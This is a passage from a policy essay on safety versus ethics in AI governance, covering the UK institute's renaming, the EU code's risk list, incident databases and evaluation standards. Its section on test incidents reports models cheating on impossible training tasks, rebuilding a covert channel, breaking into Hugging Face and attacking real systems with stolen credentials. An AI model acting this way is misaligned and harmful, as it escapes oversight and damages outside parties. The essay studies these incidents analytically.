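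Newer evidence does not settle the question. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, treats funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap". Roytburg and Miller counted conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found an almost even split between safety and ethics, but a six-year total cannot show whether growth in one field reduced work in the other.

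Not all experts have turned their attention to catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked specialists to pick the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the top choice got only about twice that. But the survey covers only one moment, and experts' worries may differ from what funders will pay for.

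Grant records would be better evidence, especially if they showed what the same funders supported before and after 2023. Many of AI safety's early donors came from effective altruism and might otherwise have given to global health. In that case, their money would not have been diverted from work on present AI harms. Displacement is more likely in government research budgets, where one official may have to choose between the two fields.

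### Why Britain's institute dropped bias

The UK AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos Preview, began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it would examine all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. Matt Clifford, who helped organise that month's AI safety summit, told MPs that his team saw bias and discrimination as "dimensions of safety", according to a UK Parliament transcript. In an early progress report, the institute said it had hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on societal impacts.

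On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would work on criminal misuse. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on". His claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 announcement, though the institute had concentrated on severe risks from the beginning.

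This looks at first like a clear case of displacement, because the institute kept the topics that dangerous capability evaluations cover and dropped bias. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, critics including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute feared that the government was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'".

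But the government gave other reasons in its documents, which emphasise national security, crime and economic growth. The press release also announced a partnership with Anthropic to improve public services. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) added that the change matched "public expectations". He warned that models themselves might become dangerous, but did not give this as a reason to stop work on bias. Fortune (2025) compared his language with the US administration's message that week about not being too cautious with AI. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), which criticises the change, also describes a turn towards defence rather than towards fears of extinction.

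The new remit also covered present harms, such as criminals' use of AI for fraud and to make images of child abuse. A House of Lords committee had earlier called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee's examples of near-term risks included cyber attacks and child sexual exploitation material, both of which stayed in the institute's remit. The government seems to have put security ahead of fairness more than it put future risks ahead of present ones.

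Concern about catastrophe may still have contributed indirectly, because it had produced an institute full of specialists in severe risks, where bias was the easy part to cut. Without that concern, though, Britain might not have had the institute or its work on bias at all. Kyle said that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, but his letter contained no budgets. Comparing spending on those programmes before and after February 2025 would show whether the work had moved or shrunk.

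### How discrimination left the EU's required list

A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can meet the European Union AI Act's extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The independent experts who led the drafting included Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who warns of catastrophic risk, and Anka Reuel, a co-author of the sceptical 2024 review of AI and biological attacks. Their list of risks changed over four versions. The first two are *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and the final text is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

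| Version | Risks every company had to assess | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber attacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination | Required |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber attacks, CBRN weapons, loss of human oversight, manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination | Required |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber attacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control, manipulation | Optional |
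| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Companies must consider it, but may rule it out |

The final text partly reversed the third draft. Companies must now draw on a list of examples, including discrimination, privacy and child abuse images, when they compile possible risks. They then keep only the risks that meet three conditions. One condition is that the risk must be "specific to high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A company could argue that discrimination fails this condition because much older and weaker models also discriminate.

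The drafters had a legal reason for the change, because the Act's definition of systemic risk contains almost the same phrase. They also said that other laws were better suited to these risks. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group CDT, replies that those laws leave gaps. Most of the Act's rights protections apply to finished AI systems, not to the models inside them. The Digital Services Act's duty to assess risks covers only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. CDT also cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against it. If that result holds for current models, some discrimination grows with capability and should meet the condition.

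The law alone cannot explain the downgrade, because the definition was the same when the drafters wrote the first two versions. The second draft also listed specificity to high-impact capabilities among its criteria. Something else must have changed how the drafters read the law or what they prioritized.

Industry pressure is one possible explanation. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from campaign groups and researchers, says the signatories feared the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". It also quotes the chairs as explaining that they wanted to make compliance easy by using a kind of safety framework that many companies already had. Those frameworks mostly covered catastrophic risks and left out discrimination.

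This is the best evidence of displacement in either case, although the effect was indirect. Developers had written their frameworks around catastrophic risk, partly in response to the AI safety community. When European drafters used those frameworks as a model, they had a ready-made reason to leave out discrimination without arguing that it mattered less. But the omission seems to have resulted more from a wish to win over the companies, combined with a narrow reading of the law, than from any fear of catastrophe.

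Concern about catastrophe did not require the downgrade either. Two of the letter's signatories, The Future Society and Pour Demain, also work on severe AI risks. The signatories also pointed out that an international report led by Bengio himself treated bias and privacy violations as established harms of general-purpose AI.

Hugging Face also warned, in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, that effort spent on the catastrophic categories would probably leave better-evidenced risks "under-resourced". This is plausible because compliance teams have limited time. The European AI Office could check the prediction, since companies must send the office a report on each model. If almost none of those reports went beyond the four required risks, the prediction would look right.

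### When the two concerns help each other

Some researchers think concern about catastrophe increases attention to present harms rather than displacing it. Swoboda and colleagues argue that fear of catastrophe strengthens the case for regulating AI now, and that such a broad risk leads people to look at many ways AI could go wrong. The rise in concern about present harms in Hoes and Gilardi's first study fits this view, but the later studies give it only weak support.

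*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make a catastrophe more likely. For example, if disinformation had led people to distrust health officials, they would cope worse with an engineered pandemic. Because the paper leaves the likelihood of the mechanisms it proposes to later research, it shows that present harms and catastrophe could be linked, but not how strongly. Many AI ethics researchers might also dislike the reasoning because it treats discrimination as important for what it might lead to, when it already wrongs the people who suffer it.

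The political evidence is mixed. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and critic of AI hype, said after Hoes and Gilardi published their study that he had been wrong about distraction. He had also worried about competition between advocacy groups, but thought the two sides had often benefited from each other's work since Biden's order, despite their reluctance to cooperate. The British and European cases are less encouraging, because officials continued to address catastrophic risks but paid less attention to discrimination.

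Rules written for catastrophic risk can protect people from present harms if their scope is wide enough. Under the EU code, outside evaluators get access to models, including versions with few safeguards, and they could use that access to test for discrimination with little extra work. The Act's definition of a serious incident already includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But the code requires outside evaluation only for the systemic risks a company has identified, so a company that decides at the start that discrimination is not one of them does not have to let anyone test for it.

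## Incident records and the dispute over speculative harms

The European code requires companies to assess the risk of AI-aided biological attack but lets them rule out discrimination as a risk, although many people have recorded discrimination and nobody has recorded such an attack. Critics often call harms like a biological attack "speculative", by which they may mean that nobody has observed the harm yet, that nobody has explained how it would happen, or that no test could show whether it will. A harm can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

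### Three meanings of "speculative"

No recorded biological attack has depended on AI, which is a reason to be unsure how likely one is. This can't show that no such attack will happen, because every kind of harm now on record once had no recorded cases.

Failing to explain how AI would enable a harm is a more serious fault. CSIS wants testers to state what the attacker already has, which obstacle AI removes and which obstacles remain. The claim that AI could let an ordinary person build a nuclear weapon doesn't meet this standard, because a model cannot supply enriched uranium. AI helping a novice grow a virus is a scenario that does meet it, although people dispute some of the steps.

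Some harms are also hard to test even in principle. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) considers the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme by a powerful enough AI, would end in human extinction. Nobody should test this directly, and even indirect evidence usually requires building more powerful AI, which adds to the danger if the hypothesis is true.

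Researchers could study a simplified model of the world instead. An informative model would need an outcome that stands for extinction, surroundings that the AI can take apart, and some way for the AI to get around restrictions. It would also have to be simple enough for experts to prove which strategies are best. Each requirement makes the others harder to meet, so Kovarik and colleagues suggest that the danger might be invisible to current science, though they take no position on whether it exists.

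| Anticipated harm | Observed? | Mechanism worked out? | Testable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a biological weapon with AI's help | No | Yes, with disputed steps | Partly: trials can measure the help, but not how many people would attack |
| An ordinary person builds a nuclear weapon with AI's help | No | No | Tests of knowledge would miss the main obstacle, which is material |
| AI does most of the work in a serious hacking campaign | Yes, by 2025 | Yes | Yes |
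| An AI under test attacks real outside systems | Yes, in 2026 | Yes | Yes, in simulations |
| A powerful AI with the wrong goal causes human extinction | No | Only in outline | Not directly |

Dangerous capability evaluations are useful only for harms with a known mechanism, since testers must know which ability to look for.

### What incident databases record and miss

People who want to act on recorded harm need good records, but the public ones have large gaps. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examined the two best-known databases. The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents that human editors had selected from public submissions. The OECD's monitor, which uses language models to sort news stories, held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", events that could have led to harm. The monitor processes news in four-day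 windows, so it may count a later article about the same event as a new incident.

A harm reaches a database only if somebody notices it, blames AI, keeps a record and reports it, and if the database's maintainers find the report and accept it under their definition of an incident. If half of the remaining cases passed at each of these six stages, only one in 64 would reach the database. Shocking events with English-speaking victims pass easily, while a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises people in certain postcodes may never appear.

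Mengesha and colleagues show how large the gap can be. They examined how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in conversations where Americans sought support for these problems. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025. The researchers estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations that year, based on usage figures and OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

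The figure of 4 million is probably too high. It relies on failure rates that OpenAI measured on "challenging" conversations, and assumes other companies' chatbots do equally badly. It also counts bad responses, not injuries. But even if the figure is 100 times too high, the database entries are almost useless for estimating the size of the problem.

The estimate for 2024 was 2.4 million bad responses in 4 million conversations, compared with 4 million in 12 million in 2025. The failure rate fell from 60% to 33%, but the number of failures rose by two-thirds. A company could truthfully report that its chatbot had become safer even though more people received dangerous replies.

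These gaps do not consistently favour either community. Databases miss many of the slow, diffuse harms that AI ethics researchers study. Safety researchers are interested in technical incidents in which an AI system deceives its users but nobody dies, and *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that databases miss these too. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analyses 1,901 incidents, warns that media-based records overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says that databases lack the activity logs needed to work out why an AI agent failed. Developers have those logs but little incentive to share them.

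Reporting laws fill few of the gaps in incident records. California requires a handful of developers to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events, but does not require the reports to be published. The European Union's rules cover more systems, but authorities need not combine or publish the reports. Even a complete record of past incidents would omit harms that have not yet occurred. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method will not identify new ways for AI to cause harm.

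### Present harms that capability tests would miss

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed children or plausibly could have, and assigns each incident one main cause. About a third (447) involved sexualisation or sexual exploitation, often through fake images, and 69 involved self-harm.

| Main cause | Incidents | Share |
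|---|---|---|
| How people or organisations designed, deployed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
| Deliberate or improper use | 297 | 22% |
| The model's own errors or unreliability | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

The 196 model failures are the best available estimate of how many incidents testing a model by itself might have caught. The figure is rough, because two people who classified the same incidents agreed only moderately about their causes, and a model can contribute to a failure that has another main cause. Dangerous capability evaluations would have caught far fewer, probably almost none, because they look for abilities such as weapon-making and hacking.

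Three of the cases show why. At a school in Almendralejo, Spain, students used a commercial app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. The app was made for this, so nobody needed a test to discover that it could do it. In the United States, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. Tests that score one reply at a time can miss harm that builds up over months. Near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. A test could have measured the detector's error rate, but the danger came from sending armed officers before anyone had checked the alert.

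Tests of a chatbot's behaviour, rather than its dangerous abilities, can find some of these problems. Three of the 12 database entries on self-harm in 2025 were reports of safety tests that had elicited harmful replies. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's figures that ChatGPT's rate of undesired replies in difficult conversations about suicide had fallen from about 60% to 8% by late 2025.

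Military targeting errors are harder to count. Armies control most of the evidence about why a strike went wrong, so news-based databases cannot produce a reliable total. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute and Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, published a report on militaries' use of AI to choose targets. Heidy Khlaaf linked faulty AI-aided decisions in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran to civilian deaths. Dangerous capability evaluations would not help much with such errors, because they measure what a model can do at its best, while targeting errors happen when a system performs badly.

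Passing a dangerous capability evaluation is therefore no evidence that a product is safe for children, patients or civilians, even if the evaluation is good at detecting the abilities it tests for.

### What developers' misuse reports add

Developers can see harms that never reach the news. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a network of more than 20 dating apps that advertised real people but used Claude to run most of the profiles. In two weeks, more than 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The deception was invisible within any one conversation because each looked like ordinary role-play.

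The same report describes a suspected Russian espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, in which AI did much of the work. In one intrusion, the attackers took more than 300,000 national identity records. Serious AI-aided hacking is therefore a present harm. Anthropic also says some of the campaigns it found would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This claim about uplift rests on investigators' judgement, with no comparison group.

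Totals from such reports are hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that they depend on how much a company spends on detection and that they mix harm done with harm prevented. If a company doubles its investigation team and bans twice as many accounts, misuse may not have changed.

A company can also fail to record its own warnings. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that stopped Claude from blocking or logging contractors' dangerous biology requests. A later search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or red-teaming, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.

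### Five biology cases

Anthropic's September report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Two involved work that might make viruses more dangerous, one involved how viruses evade the immune system, and two involved toxins. All five users, or the services they went through, had evaded Anthropic's controls on who may use its models.

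The cases are evidence of interest from scientists with laboratories and institutional support, but much weaker evidence that Claude made anyone more dangerous. In one of the virus cases, safeguards limited the researcher to older, weaker models, which Anthropic thinks gave mostly clerical help. In another case, a newer model drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. That saved time, but the report does not show that the scientist could not have written it alone.

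Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, and says the cases are not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats". Nearly all such research also has peaceful uses. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, an outside reviewer, goes further in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, calling the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. The published evidence supports concern about the research, but not his description of the researchers as weapons developers.

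Anthropic chose the five cases because they were notable, so the cases can't show how common such work is. A more informative 30-day sweep of activity linked to institutions in hostile states found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company also has an interest in how people read the cases, because it uses them to argue for restricted access programmes like its own.

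### When the tests themselves caused harm

OpenAI had a warning before its models broke into Hugging Face, an incident it disclosed on 21 July 2026. According to the timeline that CSIS cites, weeks before the break-in, models in training had faced tasks that were unintentionally impossible and had used shared systems to coordinate ways of cheating. OpenAI fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. Within days the models had recreated their communication channel, which they later used during the break-in.

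Anthropic then searched its records and reported three incidents on 30 July, and later added a fourth from January. Its models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database.

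The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that this time the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model used it to take unauthorised actions. By late August, incidents had involved models from at least three companies, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026).

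Many people took the Hugging Face break-in as evidence of dangerous ability combined with loss of control. Experts quoted in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) call it a wake-up call. Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames the company. In AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?*, she says OpenAI neglected "very basic engineering practices" that would have prevented the break-in. She adds that talk of rogue machines lets the company avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. She also told reporters that the test environment was never truly sealed, because the models could reach a service for downloading software. Scientific American asked another expert, Alan Woodward, whether the agent had really run amok, and he said no.

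Anthropic's account of its own incidents supports both readings. In July the company called them closer to operational failures, and it still believes that none would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. But in September it concluded that the models had also behaved badly. When researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and gave it clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model hardly changed its behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

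Carelessness alone cannot explain that difference, because all three models faced the same simulation. Khlaaf's explanation is still more useful for preventing a repeat, since engineers know how to isolate a computer but nobody knows how to guarantee a model's behaviour. It also rightly blames the people who ran the tests. But better isolation would not protect customers who deliberately connect such a model to the internet.

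The incidents also reveal a gap in pre-release testing. Hacking tests had already shown that models like these could break into weakly defended networks, but Anthropic's behavioral checks had not indicated that one would keep attacking despite strong signs that its targets were real. A capability score cannot indicate this either, because it measures only whether a model is able to attack.

### Comparing a frequent harm with a rare one

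Suppose a regulator has one team and two problems. Chatbots contribute to 1,000 deaths a year, a figure that everyone accepts. An AI-aided attack would kill a million people, but estimates of its probability in any year range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. All these numbers are invented. The expected number of deaths from an attack is its probability multiplied by the number it would kill:

lowest estimate: 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 deaths a year

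highest estimate: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 deaths a year

The attack has a higher expected death toll than the chatbots only if its probability is above 1 in 1,000. At the lowest estimate of that probability, the attack's expected toll is a tenth of the chatbots' toll, and at the highest it is ten times as large.

Suppose the regulator gives the lowest estimate a 90% chance of being right and the highest a 10% chance. The expected toll of the attack is then 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,090 deaths a year. If the team could halve either harm, it would save 545 lives a year by working on the attack and 500 by working on chatbots. The regulator should narrowly prefer to work on the attack, even though it is 90% sure that the attack is the smaller problem.

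A test could improve that decision. For example, it might be right 80% of the time, where the right result is an alarm if the high estimate is true and no alarm if the low one is.

| What the regulator learns | What the team works on | Expected lives saved a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The attack | 545 |
| The result of the 80% test | The attack after an alarm, otherwise chatbots | 779 |
| The true probability | The attack if it is 1 in 100, otherwise chatbots | 950 |

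The imperfect test saves 234 lives a year, mostly because the team can work on chatbot harms when it detects no danger. People who care most about present harms therefore have a reason to want good tests for anticipated harms.

But a test has value only if some result would change the decision. If the team could cut the risk of an attack by just 5%, it would save at most 500 lives a year, no more than it would save by working on chatbots. The test would then be worthless for this choice, however accurate it was. Advocates of acting on catastrophic risk need evidence both that the risk is real and that their remedies work.

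Real capability tests also narrow the range less than this invented one, because they cannot measure how many people would attempt an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it hard to prove that a system cannot do a dangerous task, so a test that detects no such ability may offer little reassurance. A count of deaths also leaves out discrimination and humiliation, which wrong their victims even when nobody dies.

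Mengesha and colleagues decline to estimate a harm when its plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. That rule is sensible for publishing statistics, but a regulator cannot avoid the choice in the same way, because leaving the team in place also has consequences.

### Acting on the record or acting earlier

A strong argument for acting only on recorded harm is that it lets regulators correct their mistakes. When victims exist, a regulator can find out what happened to them, try a remedy and see whether the number of cases falls. With a catastrophe that has never happened, nobody can tell whether a policy prevented it or whether it was never going to occur. Anyone can also make an imagined disaster outweigh a real harm by supposing enough deaths, and some of the people supplying the estimates work for companies with a stake in the answer. Meanwhile, most present harm goes unrecorded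 and unaddressed. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) describes a related worry that researchers who design safety tests from theory may miss how real products fail.

The case for acting earlier is that some harms are too large to learn from afterwards. Regulators can improve chatbots after the first complaints, but the first successful biological attack might kill more people than years of chatbot failures. Records also arrive late, as when Anthropic did not discover its January 2026 incident until August. AI ethics researchers often want to act early too. Jiao and colleagues, for example, recommend assessing AI systems before schools use them, without waiting for each school to record a child's injury.

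Waiting for a record makes most sense when a harm begins with small cases that people can notice and recover from. The test incidents partly fit this description, and Anthropic has since added tests and monitoring to catch similar behaviour. OpenAI also had an early warning, but resumed training after fixing only the immediate weaknesses. A biological attack might give no such warning, and researchers can test part of its mechanism, so the lack of a recorded case is a poor reason to ignore it. No available test can measure the probability of extinction from a misdirected AI, so anyone who wants to act on that risk has to rely on theoretical argument, to which a model's score on a virology or hacking test adds little.

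## Evaluation standards both communities could accept

Critics and defenders of dangerous capability evaluations often ask developers for the same things. Heidy Khlaaf wanted Anthropic to publish a false positive rate and a comparison with existing security tools. Barnett and Thiergart, who fear losing control of AI, wanted developers to publish and defend the assumptions behind a reassuring result. People can support both requests however likely they think a catastrophe is. Several groups have turned requests like these into written standards, and a checklist combining those standards would cover most of what either community has asked for.

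### What existing standards cover

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for reporting the results of chemical and biological question sets. Developers who follow it state which threat a test relates to and which scores would show that a model has or lacks the dangerous ability. They also report how long people had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements about what the results mean. The standard builds on model cards, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2019 as short public documents on how well a model works and for whom. Safety researchers are extending a format that came from AI ethics. But STREAM covers only reporting, so a company could meet every criterion with a bad test if it described the test accurately.

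Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union agreed on *Best Practice* (2026), a guide to automated tests from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It advises testers to decide why they are testing and define the ability they want to measure before they start. It also warns that automatic marking can lead testers to test whatever a computer can easily mark. The guide does not cover uplift trials, red-teaming, tests of what a model is inclined to do, or the interpretation of results, which make up much of what the two communities argue about.

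The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how models do on tests before release and how they behave in the world. It gives three causes. Many tests don't measure the ability they claim to, good scores don't reliably predict behaviour in real use, and nobody can anticipate every way a model might fail. Better test design can reduce the first two problems, but the third requires someone to keep checking for new failures after release.

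Others have focused on who does the testing. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, criticised a system where "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that all evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer. The fullest guidance for human trials is *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts rules from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common system for reporting problems that outsiders find after release.

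### Nine items

| Item | Failure it prevents | Who has asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated threat model or harm pathway | Nobody can connect the score to a particular harm | Peppin and colleagues; *STREAM (ChemBio)* |
| Defined construct | People read a narrow score as a broad ability | Raji and colleagues; Bean and colleagues |
| Comparison with existing tools | AI gets the blame for help that a search engine also gives | Khlaaf; Peppin and colleagues |
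| Elicitation effort | A half-hearted test produces false reassurance | Barnett and Thiergart; *STREAM (ChemBio)* |
| Error rates | People mistake luck or false alarms for ability | Khlaaf; Schneier and Lie; Canadian AI Safety Institute |
| Affected groups | A harmless average conceals harm to a minority | Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues; *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* |
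| Outside access | Developers grade their own work | Shevlane and colleagues; Khlaaf; Chowdhury |
| Declared interests | Readers don't know that a tester depends on the developer | Canadian AI Safety Institute; *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* |
| Follow-up after release | Harms that appear only in use go unnoticed | Longpre and colleagues; Mengesha and colleagues |

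Testers should write down the first four items before they see any results. Otherwise Larch, the invented company with a virology test, could stop elicitation at 55 or choose whichever baseline made its model look safest.

Error rates are the easiest item to add, yet almost no benchmarks separate real differences from noise, according to Anka Reuel in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI. Reuel also worked on the sceptical 2024 review of AI and biological attacks, so both camps have heard this complaint from the same person.

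### Four meanings of "uplift"

A comparison with existing tools is useful only if people agree on what they are comparing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* shows that major organisations use "uplift" in conflicting ways. In a RAND paper, it means any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, used it for studies of how bad actors might use AI to do harm. Anthropic uses it similarly for weapons but gives no method for measuring it. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and has applied it to differences between versions of a model, with no people involved.

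Larch could therefore report several uplift figures for the same model. Graduates using it scored 18 points higher than those using an internet search, which is uplift in RAND's sense. In the British sense, the 18 points count only if they would help an attacker, which is uncertain because the questions are about harmless viruses. If the old model scored 66 by itself and the new one 74, the uplift in OpenAI's sense is eight points. A reader who saw only the word "uplift" would not know which sense Larch meant.

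The word also implies improvement, although AI can make people do worse. The guidelines therefore use "treatment effect" for a change in either direction. Their template requires researchers to name the participants, the kind of AI access, the outcome, the comparison and the period. The main result of the Active Site trial would then read roughly like this: Among 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience, 5.2% of those with access to mid-2025 models completed the core tasks within eight weeks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The risk ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, and any claim about other people, models or tasks needs more evidence. This wording makes it harder to misreport the result as "AI doesn't help" or "AI teaches novices to make viruses".

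The 33 guidelines also cover pre-registration, checks on whether the comparison group secretly used AI, and disclosure of any support from the company whose model is being tested, including free access to its models. Researchers should state in advance how they expect AI to change the outcome and what might prevent that change. They should also use the same instruments in both groups to look for harms such as lost skills and psychological effects.

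The guidelines recommend a significance level of 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims that AI causes something. This would prevent many false headlines, but it fits safety decisions badly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% at that level, with a two-sided test, researchers would need about 540 people in each of two groups, or seven times as many in total as Active Site recruited. A much smaller trial would usually miss a real doubling, and a developer could then cite the lack of a significant result as reassurance.

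The strict significance level makes sense for claiming that AI has an effect. For a release decision, the upper end of the confidence interval is more useful, because it shows how large an effect could plausibly be given the data. The guidelines partly support this, since they recommend reporting intervals and treating significance as a matter of degree. Nobody has yet tested whether following all 33 guidelines produces better studies, and the paper offers no lighter version for small teams.

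### A shared minimum for capability thresholds

A good test still leaves each company free to decide which result matters. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold for all developers, with a shared way of measuring it. Companies could set stricter thresholds but not looser ones. For cyber attacks and biological weapons, they begin with expected harm, which for each kind of attack is

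E = N × P × h,

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm that a success does. The harm a model adds is the value of *E* with the model minus its value without it.

The researchers estimate by this method that giving the public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in damage from cyber attacks. To keep the added damage below $1 billion, a figure they take from California law, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access would give them. These figures are only illustrations. Many inputs are the researchers' own estimates, and the calculation ignores the help AI gives to defenders. California's $1 billion figure also refers to a single incident, while the researchers' limit is a yearly total.

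Their proposed cyber minimum does not depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model could complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed computing budget and a number of attempts set in advance. They use a confidence interval to guard against lucky results, but with the method they name, even one success puts the lower limit above zero, so one lucky success would trigger the rule. That is defensible because a single success shows that the model can complete the attack.

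Unlucky failures are a bigger problem. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has about a 60% chance of failing ten in a row. Testers would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Anterola and colleagues could not set a defensible minimum for biology. They found no unsaturated test that covers the whole path to an attack and has been validated by specialists outside one company. Cyber estimates can be checked against records of real attacks, but there are almost no sophisticated biological attacks to check against. They describe a possible future rule that would apply when AI multiplied an attacker's chance of success by a set amount, such as two, mainly by helping with the hands-on stages where attackers now fail. Question sets barely test those stages.

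One proposed threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a model making AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. All three leading companies could accept this under their existing wording. But nobody could confirm that a model had crossed the threshold until after three months of very rapid progress.

Shared minimums would partly address Khlaaf and Myers West's objection that companies set their own limits, especially if lawmakers chose the minimums. For now, no authority could enforce them. California can penalise developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, but not for falling short of a common standard.

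### Reporting flaws after release

Someone who discovers that a model gives dangerous advice may not know whom to tell. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three allow anonymous reports, and eight share reports with other organisations. Their forms have 7 to 53 fields. Only one system explains what to do about child abuse images, even though a well-meaning reporter could break the law by sending them.

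Their own system, FLARE-AI, has six required fields and can send a single report to several developers and databases, which matters when the same trick works on many companies' models. It defines a flaw to include any undesirable effect of using an AI system, so it can take a report about virology advice or about a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The team includes the AI hype critic Arvind Narayanan and specialists in computer security. One of its leaders, Avijit Ghosh, also helped lead *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which maps gaps in the testing of AI's social effects.

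A reporting system still depends on somebody recognising a flaw. A person whose mood worsens over six months of conversation with an AI system may never connect the change to the conversations. The people who receive reports must also act on them, and a better reporting form does not ensure that they will.

### Two tests side by side

The checklist should work for both present and anticipated harms. For example, it should work for a team testing whether a model helps novices grow a virus, and for a team testing whether a companion chatbot, which acts as a friend or partner, makes users more likely to harm themselves.

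| Item | Virus test | Companion chatbot test | Does the requirement carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
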